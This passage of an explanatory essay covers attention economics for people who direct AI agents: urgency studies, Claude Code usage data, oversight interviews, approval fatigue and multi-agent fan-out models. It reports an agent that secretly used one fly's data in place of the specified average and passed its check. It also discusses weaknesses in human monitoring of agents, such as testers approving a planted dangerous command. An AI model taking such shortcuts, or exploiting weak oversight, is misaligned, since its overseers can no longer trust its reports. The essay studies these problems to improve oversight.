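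Among 618 firms, those whose executives scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 7% higher sales, after allowing for employees, capital, country and industry. Because a firm's success may shape how its executive spends the week, Bandiera and colleagues also examined 200 firms with records from before and after the current executive's appointment. Firms that later appointed high-scoring executives had not been growing more productive beforehand, and the difference appeared only about three years after the appointment. If a firm's success determined how its executive spent the week, we would expect the difference to appear sooner.

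This is decent evidence that the direction of an executive's attention matters, but it doesn't show that every executive should hold more meetings. The data can't separate the effects of what executives do from those of their personality or skill. Bandiera and colleagues also estimated a model in which some firms need leaders and others need managers. It fitted the data better than one in which leaders are best everywhere, and implied that about 17% of firms had the wrong type. The rate was 36% in the lower-income countries and 5% in the richer ones. So an executive can spend the week on worthwhile activities and still neglect what the firm needs.

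### Urgent tasks and better-paid tasks

A chief executive's diary doesn't show what the executive turned down, so it can't show whether attention went to the most valuable task available. Experiments can, because the experimenter sets the value of each task. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) tested whether people choose urgent tasks even when they have no good reason to. People often do have a good reason, since the important task may be harder, the urgent one may bring a more certain reward, or they may plan to do the important one afterwards.

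Their experiments tried to remove these reasons. In one, described in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, 124 people chose between two product reviews to write. One paid three chocolates and the other five, and almost everyone chose five. The researchers told another group that the three-chocolate task would expire in 10 minutes and the five-chocolate task in 24 hours. Of this group, 31% chose three. In a later version with money, which Wu (2024) describes in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, the urgent task paid 12 cents and the other 16. People had ample time for either but could do only one, so the deadline was no reason to accept less.

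The effect is moderate. In the comparison group, 13.3% chose the smaller reward, according to *Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy. Urgency therefore raised that share by about 18 percentage points, but 69% still chose the larger reward. If each group had about 62 people, the data would fit an increase of anywhere from 4 to 32 points. The smaller reward was also only two chocolates less, and people might resist urgency better when more is at stake.

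Zhu's explanation is that a short deadline draws attention to time and away from the reward. People who felt busy in general were more likely to choose the urgent task. If that holds outside the laboratory, the people with the least attention to spare are the most likely to give it to less rewarding tasks. A long deadline may also do harm. Medical Xpress (2018) reports related work by a Johns Hopkins researcher in which a distant deadline made an unimportant task seem harder, which made people more inclined to put it off or give up.

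The urgency effect has little independent confirmation. FORRT's online atlas of replications covers 38 findings from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which published the urgency experiments, but the urgency effect is not among them. Of those 38 findings, 24 failed to replicate, 7 replicated and 7 had mixed results. Researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt, so this doesn't mean the urgency effect has a 63% chance of being false, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a single paper.

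In Wu's own experiments, for a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, people made the opposite mistake. Players ordered a list of tasks that each had a deadline and a point value. Suppose two tasks take five turns each. One is worth 200 points and due on turn 5, and the other is worth 250 and due on turn 20. Doing the urgent one first earns 450 points, while doing the important one first earns only 250. Players who chose tasks as they went along gave too much weight to points and missed deadlines. Those who planned the whole order in advance did nearly as well as possible.

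The two results are compatible, because people may respond mainly to whichever feature stands out. Zhu and colleagues found that some people responded to a deadline even when it didn't matter. Wu displayed the value of every task as a number, and people paid too little attention to deadlines that did matter. Offices have many visible deadlines, but few tasks there come with a numerical value.

In Wu's second experiment, players who could switch tasks partway through scored 72% on average, while those who had to finish each task scored 80%. The more often players switched, the worse they did. Switching never helped in this game, but a manager sometimes has to drop one task for another, so switching could do less harm in an office.

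People are drawn to small tasks as well as urgent ones. In an experiment, people playing a game with several tasks tended to do the small ones first, and to keep doing so even when a larger one offered more for the effort. Rusou, Amar and Ayal call this the smaller tasks trap in *The psychology of task management* (2020).

There is little field evidence on the same question. Wilcox used records of more than half a million tasks from thousands of users of a task-management app. Busy people finished tasks sooner after missing a deadline than less busy people did, perhaps because they felt they were using their time well and so were less discouraged. This suggests that busy people stay motivated, but the records don't show whether they finished the tasks most worth finishing.

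### From managers to AI directors

None of these researchers studied people directing AI, so anything their work implies about directors is inference. The pull of interruptions seems most likely to carry over. An agent's question is small, and the agent waits for the answer, so it has both features that attracted people in the experiments. Checking whether the agents are working toward the right goal is a larger job, and skipping it usually has no consequences that day.

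The wrong choice could waste hours of agents' work. Suppose a director has half an hour and ten waiting questions. Each question takes three minutes to answer and would save an agent half an hour of waiting, so answering all ten saves five agent-hours. The director could instead spend the time rereading the specification. If there is a 10% chance that it contains a mistake that would waste 100 agent-hours, and rereading would find it, rereading saves ten agent-hours on average. But the screen shows only the questions. Wu's result suggests that directors might choose differently if it also displayed the expected savings from each option.

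Slow problems may get even less attention. If an agent's work deteriorates a little each month, a director who judges it against its recent work may never see a shortfall large enough to investigate, like the manager with the late deliveries. In Ocasio's theory, a problem also needs a way to reach the director. A failed test triggers an alert, but nothing alerts the director when code gradually becomes harder to maintain. When the director does notice a problem, Cyert and March would expect them to look near the symptom first, by correcting the output or adding an instruction, before asking whether the task made sense.

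The calm weeks of chief executives probably carry over less well to directing AI agents. Executives have assistants, and subordinates who deal with most questions before they reach the top, but a director of AI agents may have neither. Bandiera and colleagues quote the management writer Peter Drucker, who observed in 1967 that knowledge workers need much more of a superior's time than manual workers do. To judge whether they did their work well, the superior first has to think through with them what to do and why. Agents on open-ended work may take up a director's time in the same way, and one person can start agents in much larger numbers than a manager could hire staff.

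Unlike an employee, an agent can be paused, which should help a director because the agent's work then mostly stays as it was. In Radner and Rothschild's terms, pausing brings *D* close to zero. If *D* were 0.1 instead of 1 in the example with identical projects, a manager could keep 50 projects improving instead of five, though they would improve almost too slowly to notice. The benefit disappears if the agent keeps running. An agent that has misunderstood its goal can do damage faster than a neglected employee would, which makes *D* larger.

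Being able to copy agents changes which rule is sensible. A director can give five copies of an agent the same task, back the one doing best and discard the rest, without having to consider anyone's career. That makes it easier to treat work as a contest between rival designs, where backing the leader is a good rule. But someone still has to compare the five, and when the work is hard to judge, this could take more attention than carefully directing one agent.

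Logs should make directors easier to study than managers. Bandiera and colleagues had to phone every day and still missed everything shorter than 15 minutes, whereas the software that runs agents can record the time of every question and reply, and which agents a director hasn't looked at for a week. A log of approvals is less informative, because it shows that somebody clicked a button but not whether they had read the request.

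## What people check when they direct AI agents

Transcripts of people's sessions with AI agents show more about their attention than a log of approvals does. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model read transcripts of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The results are most informative about how people set goals. Other studies look at what people watch while an agent works and what they review afterward.

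### Setting goals

The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

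Suppose a director asks an agent to convert a firm's invoices to a new format, and says the job is finished when the totals match. The director has made two planning decisions. If the agent then proposes leaving out invoices from before 2015 and the director allows it, the agent has made a planning decision too, and it might cost the firm money. The shares count decisions without weighing them, so the 30% of planning that people leave to Claude could matter very little or a great deal. They also don't measure time. A director can set a goal in one sentence and then spend an hour on a single line of code.

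Anthropic's model rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating depended on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never written code can rate as an expert by knowing exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce. In typical novice sessions, each instruction led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output. In expert sessions, it led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. An expert's instruction gets more done, but its output takes about 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, compared with less than two and a half minutes for a novice's.

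Much of this difference seems to come from what experts work on. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions and 63% more output. Without the adjustments, the gaps are about 140% and 430%.

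Experts also succeeded more often. When success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and people rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28% to 33%. Some of this difference may be circular, because a person who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert and is also more likely to have a passing test on record. Novices gave up on 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else, but a session that ends early gives a person little chance to show expertise.

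Interviews help explain why people put so much effort into planning. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most of the 17 used agents every day. The developers wrote standing instructions, drafted plans with the agent, cut large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves and left the rest to the agent. They did this partly to save attention later, since a small, well-specified change is easier to review and repair. But they didn't always know in advance how much detail an agent needed, and past some point, writing the instructions takes longer than doing the task.

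### Watching the agent work

Once an agent is running, its director can approve actions one at a time or let them all through and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how this choice changes with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full automatic approval. Among those with around 750 sessions, more than 40% did. Yet interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns for people with about 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users. (A turn is everything the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

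Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. If so, they have shifted their attention from routine requests to the moments when it can change the outcome, as a director with limited attention should.

The figures also fit less flattering explanations. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of turns means fewer interruptions per action than a beginner's 5%. Beginners can also stop an agent by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. The two averages don't show whether the people who switched on automatic approval are the ones who interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers toward approving by hand. The most experienced users are also unusual. The study followed people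 who had signed up since September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

People often interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, found Claude slow, stuck or excessive in 17%, and already had enough help to go on alone in 7%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or corrections in only about 3 turns in 100.

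The agent's questions also take up attention. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or access. These questions bring the director back when the agent is unsure, which is useful if the agent is unsure where it is likely to be wrong. But the agent doesn't ask about mistakes it makes confidently, and the mere urgency effect suggests that directors will tend to answer waiting questions before looking for those mistakes.

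One result suggests that people don't concentrate their attention on the difficult work. Among actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of those serving the simplest goals showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those serving complex goals, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That seems right, but it means people watched less where watching took the most work, whether or not mistakes there would do the most harm.

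Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Two said that correcting an agent halfway was unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers had little to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents can now work for hours, so a mistake in the first ten minutes can waste much more time.

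Watching everything agents do would take too long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. The agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take 29 minutes to read, probably longer than looking up the answer.

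### Reviewing the result

Most of the checking developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues happened after the agent had finished. The developers relied on four rules of thumb, which the researchers regard as an example of Simon's satisficing.

One rule is to judge the work by the plan. A developer who has agreed on a plan with the agent assumes that the agent followed it and doesn't check the steps. This fails when the agent departs from the plan but the result still looks right. Passi and Singh saw this happen in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on fruit fly movement. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it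 reviewed how the agent had worked. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and with an atypical fly the number would have been wrong too.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that code is correct. Reading test results is much faster than reading code, and one developer thought people could stop reading code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But code can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests leave out a requirement. This is a particular risk when the agent also wrote the tests, because it may have gotten the same requirement wrong in both.

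Skimming is a third shortcut, and it works for errors that look odd, such as a missing file or an unnecessary function. In the fly laboratory, a scientist could tell a lot from a glance at a graph of two leg positions. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines on the graph don't, something has gone wrong. But some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks reasonable.

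The riskiest habit is probably trusting the agent on work the developer doesn't know well. One developer shipped a feature in the programming language Go, which they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Reviewing unfamiliar code takes as much attention as reviewing familiar code, but the reviewer catches less because they don't know what a mistake would look like. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when the agents agreed. A second agent helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, as with Deutsch's duplicate filters.

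The developers used these shortcuts selectively. One read and approved every line of their part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

Users with a wider range of work make similar distinctions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 students and professionals about times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. They had checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, when the task didn't interest them, and when they were confident in the AI. Rational inattention would justify each of these except lack of interest, which doesn't affect how likely a mistake is or how much harm it would do. It would justify checking less out of confidence only if that confidence was warranted. Some participants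 knew they were skipping checks, while others realized it only when something went wrong, as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

### An experiment with hidden faults

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested how well people find faults without being alerted to them. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

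People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Whether people fixed the faulty code depended on whether they tested a particular requirement of the task. Those who did fixed the fault in 26 of 40 cases, and the others fixed it in 2 of 31. Laziness explains few of the failures, because in 65 of the 71 cases people did something beyond running the required checks. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily expose this fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

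Knowing the subject helped people decide what to test. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the view that people learn where to look just by using agents often.

Feedback seems to have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their success rate with hidden faults then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

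It's hard to say whether people would do better or worse at work than in the study. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, which gave participants far more reason to be suspicious than a good agent normally would. But nothing they cared about depended on the code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Approval fatigue

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. Part of their case is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many routine requests tend to approve later ones without reading them. They reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the agreement among the three is weaker support than it looks.

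*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Most requests are harmless, and a director who read each one carefully might approve just as many, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was tired or careless.

A better test is to insert a request that nobody should approve. A research firm did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

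Approval fatigue would produce that fall, but the fall might also reflect who reaches 50 requests, since people who approve everything quickly get there sooner. Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command when they had seen few requests. Most of them were presumably not reading closely to begin with. They were working in a test environment on code that wasn't their own, which gave them less reason to care than a developer has at work. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and a study in which people did well would have been less useful for that purpose.

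Passi and Singh think approval is often the wrong thing to ask people for. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Otherwise, the person who clicks "approve" is mainly there to take the blame. Their evidence is a close study of a few cases, so it can't show how often this happens. But most of the 1,053 testers didn't use the button that would have stopped the command.

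### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that, over months and years, "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this irony of automation in 1983: a machine that does the routine work deprives its operator of the practice needed to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply her point to agents.

The claim that people lose skills when they direct AI agents has less measurement behind it than approval fatigue does. The evidence cited for it includes a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, research on skill loss in other kinds of automated work, and people's own accounts. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees also said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". A developer in the earlier interviews spent a long time changing something as small as a font size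 because they hadn't written the code, but that shows unfamiliarity with one program rather than a general loss of skill. A direct test would follow people who direct agents for a year or more and check whether they became worse at finding mistakes than similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the damage could spread to the agents. If developers train models on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever plans are fluent and easy to skim, training will favor such plans over correct ones. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it.

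They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent requests authority to act, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. The Python experiment partly supports both sides. People did get better after one round of feedback, but their vigilance after an obvious failure may have been brief. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task. That last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

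### Better advice and less effort

The worry that good AI makes people careless is older than coding agents. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematics. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had no AI advice. The others received advice of randomly assigned quality and knew roughly how good it was. Recruiters with the better of two imperfect AIs spent less time on each résumé, followed the advice more automatically and judged less accurately than those with the worse one.

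Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter can always judge a candidate correctly by making an effort, but makes it only when the AI's signal leaves them unsure enough. Suppose half the candidates are good and the recruiter values avoiding the effort a tenth as much as making a correct decision. With an AI that would be right 75% of the time on its own, the recruiter examines 80% of the résumés and gets 1% of all decisions wrong. If the AI would be right 87.5% of the time, the recruiter examines only 41% and gets 1.6% wrong.

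The stronger AI leads to more mistakes, but the recruiter is still better off. The value of the correct decisions minus the effort is 0.91 per résumé with the weaker AI and 0.94 with the stronger one. "Falling asleep" is therefore sensible for the recruiter, and it harms the firm only if a wrong decision matters more to the firm than to the recruiter.

The experiment also supports a different criticism, that recruiters overruled the AI too often and in the wrong places. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI alone was right about 85% of the time, so a recruiter who always accepted its advice would have judged between four and five more of the 44 résumés correctly. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate,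 because it was small and the AIs' descriptions differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. Collins is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort.

The Python experiment and the dangerous-command study later tested related ideas, and both found that people miss a great deal when nothing has recently gone wrong. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI at random, but these studies did not, so they don't show whether a better agent would have made people less careful.

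### Telling neglect from economy

Engineers whose agents write ten times what they could read in a working week have to check selectively. Even when people could read everything, it may not be worth the time. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, each takes five seconds to read, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. Reading them all takes about eight minutes a day, or nearly 14 hours for every dangerous request. If a dangerous request would lose only an afternoon's work, the director should approve all requests without reading them. If it would lose the customer database, the director should read every request or, better, make sure the agent can't reach the database.

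People seem to decide fairly sensibly when to check an agent's work. They reject plans 13 times as often as permission requests, and a bad plan can waste much more work than a typical command. They also read code more closely when others depend on it. They are much less impressive at the checking itself. They repeat general checks that couldn't reveal the fault, trust agents most on the subjects they know least about, and feel almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Knowing which requirement to test would help them more than having more time.

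It is hard to tell from the usual records whether directors are saving attention sensibly or neglecting their work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, but that would also happen if the agent had improved and its director had noticed. Thorough checks of a random sample of accepted work would help estimate how many faults there were to find. If those faults are rare or easy to repair, the directors were right to let them through.

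Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in agents' output, which would be most informative if the errors varied in how much harm they could do. Directors who economize on attention should catch more of the harmful errors, and should check more after learning that an agent has become less reliable. If they catch harmful and trivial errors equally rarely, even when the two are equally easy to spot, they aren't allocating their attention according to potential harm. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is a form of surveillance. Directors may also learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones. The number of errors needed is manageable. To distinguish a catch rate of 17% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence, a firm would need about 105 harmful errors and 105 trivial ones. A team of 20 directors who each encountered one planted error a week would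 get through them in under three months.

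## Sharing one person among several AI agents

A director who knows how closely to check each agent still has to decide how many to run and which to help first when several need attention at once. More than twenty years ago, robotics researchers began studying how many machines one person can run, hoping that one operator could control several robots or drones.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

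Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with what happens when an operator turns away from a robot. The robot makes progress for a while and then gets stuck or wanders off course. Its neglect time is how long it stays useful, and its interaction time is the human time it needs whenever the operator comes back to it. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy, is then:

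fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI agent works for 20 minutes on its own and then needs 5 minutes of its director's attention. During those 20 minutes the director can attend to four other agents for 5 minutes each, so one person can direct five agents, a fan-out of five.

Fan-out rises when neglect time grows or interaction time shrinks, but changing one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and can then run alone for a long time. Writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would be worse off. Checking an AI agent's work can also cancel the gain from a longer run. If an agent runs for 200 minutes instead of 20 and produces ten times as much to check, interaction time rises from 5 minutes to 50 and the fan-out is still five. A higher fan-out also doesn't always mean more output.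 An operator can handle more slow robots than fast ones because a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, but each slow robot does less in the same time.

Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea in *Fan-out* by having people race to search simulated mazes with 18 robots available. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a short way ahead. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept an average of 9.1 planning robots moving. All the robots had the same controls, and the interaction time implied by the results was nearly the same for each type, as the formula predicts.

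Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting robots run until they got stuck. This gave figures that were too high, because operators often stepped in sooner, either because they saw a dead end ahead or because they didn't trust the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the further actual fan-out falls below what the robot's ability would allow. A director who spends 5 minutes checking an agent after every 10 minutes of work has a fan-out of three, even if the agent could have run for 20 minutes.

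### Waiting and recovering context

The formula assumes that the director turns to an agent the moment it needs help and instantly remembers what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If waiting and recovering context add 5 minutes to each interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from five to three. (Cummings and Mitchell count recovering context as part of interaction time, but the total is 10 minutes either way.)

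They estimated the effect with 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones. Including waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Most waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. These unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits while the operator was busy with another drone. One version of the software showed upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users spent so long perfecting the schedule that they missed drones already in trouble. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence against that design.

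For AI agents, the cause of the delay matters more than the formula suggests. Recovering context takes the director's time, so if it takes 5 minutes, three agents are the most the director can keep busy. Waiting in a queue doesn't take the director's time. If a director who can just keep up with five agents adds a sixth, each agent waits 5 minutes per round, but the director is as busy as before and the six agents get as much done as the five did. Counting waiting time against an agent makes sense for drones, which may crash while they wait, but a coding agent that waits usually just finishes later. If an agent waits because nobody has noticed its question, the director may have time to spare, and a better alert would help.

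Queues also form before the director is fully occupied. Suppose the working and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5 minutes, with exponential distributions, a common assumption in queueing theory. Each of five agents then waits an average of about 6 minutes per round, although the director is idle a fifth of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the director should run four agents, which would keep the director busy 69% of the time.

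The formula also treats the agents as alike and independent. Robots in different parts of a maze come close to this, but two coding agents may edit the same file, or one may need the other's result. Five agents form 10 pairs that could conflict, and ten agents form 45. Interaction time probably also grows with the number of agents, because Olsen and Wood count the time a person takes to monitor all the robots, choose one and recall its situation. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption for AI is that a person can tell when neglect time has ended. Olsen and Wood's robots stopped when they were stuck, but an agent that has misunderstood its goal keeps working and looks busy.

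### People running parallel coding agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run coding agents in parallel and found several of these problems. Running three agents at a time was most common. The developers often missed errors and requests for clarification, and one forgot what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Another found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

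Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that works out which tasks can safely run at the same time, logs each agent's session and shows every agent's status on one screen. When an agent has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks. Sixteen developers from the researchers' company tried it. Each worked on two small projects of six tasks, with 20 minutes per project, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot, an existing coding assistant, for the other. Long and colleagues varied the order and which project went with which setup.

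| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and developers ran about one more agent at their busiest. The differences in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement.

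The gain in throughput can't all be due to better monitoring, because the tool also planned the work, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Fourteen developers finished all six tasks with the tool and so had no chance to do more. Six of the eight who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, which would make the measured gain too small.

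A larger difficulty is that Long and colleagues did not ask the developers to review or merge the code. The results therefore show how many agents people can keep working, which may be more than the number whose work they can judge. Some developers also felt that they understood the work less well with the tool. Two of them said that switching between windows had made them reconstruct what each agent was doing, which helped them remember it. Recovering context takes time, but it evidently also helps people understand the work.

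### Whether an agent should ask at all

ParallelPilot makes questions easier to notice, but an agent could sometimes find the answer itself and leave the director free for other agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) worked out when an agent should look for the answer itself. Their running example is a purchasing manager with several agents. Each agent handles one purchase and lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The fact may or may not be in the records of earlier orders.

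In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and keep working or searching. If it finds the fact before the manager answers, it withdraws the question. The manager is available in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. A task is complete when the agent has the fact and has finished the work.

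The aim is to minimize the total expected cost of delays, searches, questions and answers. Each period, an unfinished task adds its delay weight *w*, which measures its urgency. Each search adds *c*, each question adds κ because it interrupts the manager, and each answer adds η because it takes the manager's time.

Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the fact and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after *k* failures:

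chance that the next search succeeds = p·α·(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p·(1 − α)^k)

With *p* at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and about 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records.

An agent that has nothing else to do should search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. Suppose *w* and η are both 1, *c* is 0.1 and the manager is available half the time. If sending a question costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. At a cost of 3, it should ask after one failed search, and at a cost of 8, after three.

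An agent can keep searching after it asks the manager. If a search succeeds, the manager doesn't have to answer, which is worth 1, and the agent avoids an average wait of two periods, which is worth 2. While the manager is away, another search is therefore worthwhile as long as its chance of success times 3 is more than 0.1, which is true until the fifth failure.

### Why other work can make an agent ask sooner

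Wang and colleagues proved that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, even though it can keep busy in the meantime. In their example, sending a question and answering it each cost 1, there is an even chance that the records contain the fact, and one search finds it if it is there. The other numbers stay the same.

If the agent has no other work, its expected total cost is 3.10 if it searches first and 3.30 if it asks first. With one period of other work, the figures are 3.60 and 3.55, so asking first becomes better. This is because the agent can work while it waits for the manager's answer, but not while it searches. An agent with other work should therefore ask immediately and search only if the manager is away. The chance that the manager will have to answer then rises from 50% to 75%.

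Letting an agent withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the software made the agent stop searching once it had asked, the agent with work would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. If it can withdraw the question, the cost falls to 3.55, but the manager has more questions to answer. A firm that judged its agents by how seldom they asked would therefore sometimes prefer the arrangement with the higher cost.

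### Which question to answer first

Answering the most urgent question first can be a mistake when several are waiting, because the agent with the most urgent task may also be the one most likely to find the answer itself.

Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks. Task A has a delay weight of 4 and a 75% chance that a search will find the missing fact. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a weight of 0.5, and only the manager can supply its fact. The manager is always available, none of the agents has other work, one search settles whether the records contain the fact, and the fees are small (0.01 for a search, and 0.05 each for sending a question and answering it). The expected total costs are:

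| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A while B's agent searches. B will probably need an answer in the next period, but one more period of delay for B loses only 1. When C joins them, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting, and the manager can't help both in the next period. The manager should instead answer B while A's agent searches, because that search succeeds three times out of four, and the manager can then help C in the next period.

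The best order has changed even though A and B are the same as before. So no score computed from each task separately can always put the questions in the right order, and this includes any label an agent attaches to its own question.

### The price of shared attention

Wang and colleagues compare the cost of two tasks when they share one person with the cost when each has its own person. They call the difference the pairwise price of shared attention. Unlike the shadow price of attention in production, it measures how much the tasks hinder each other.

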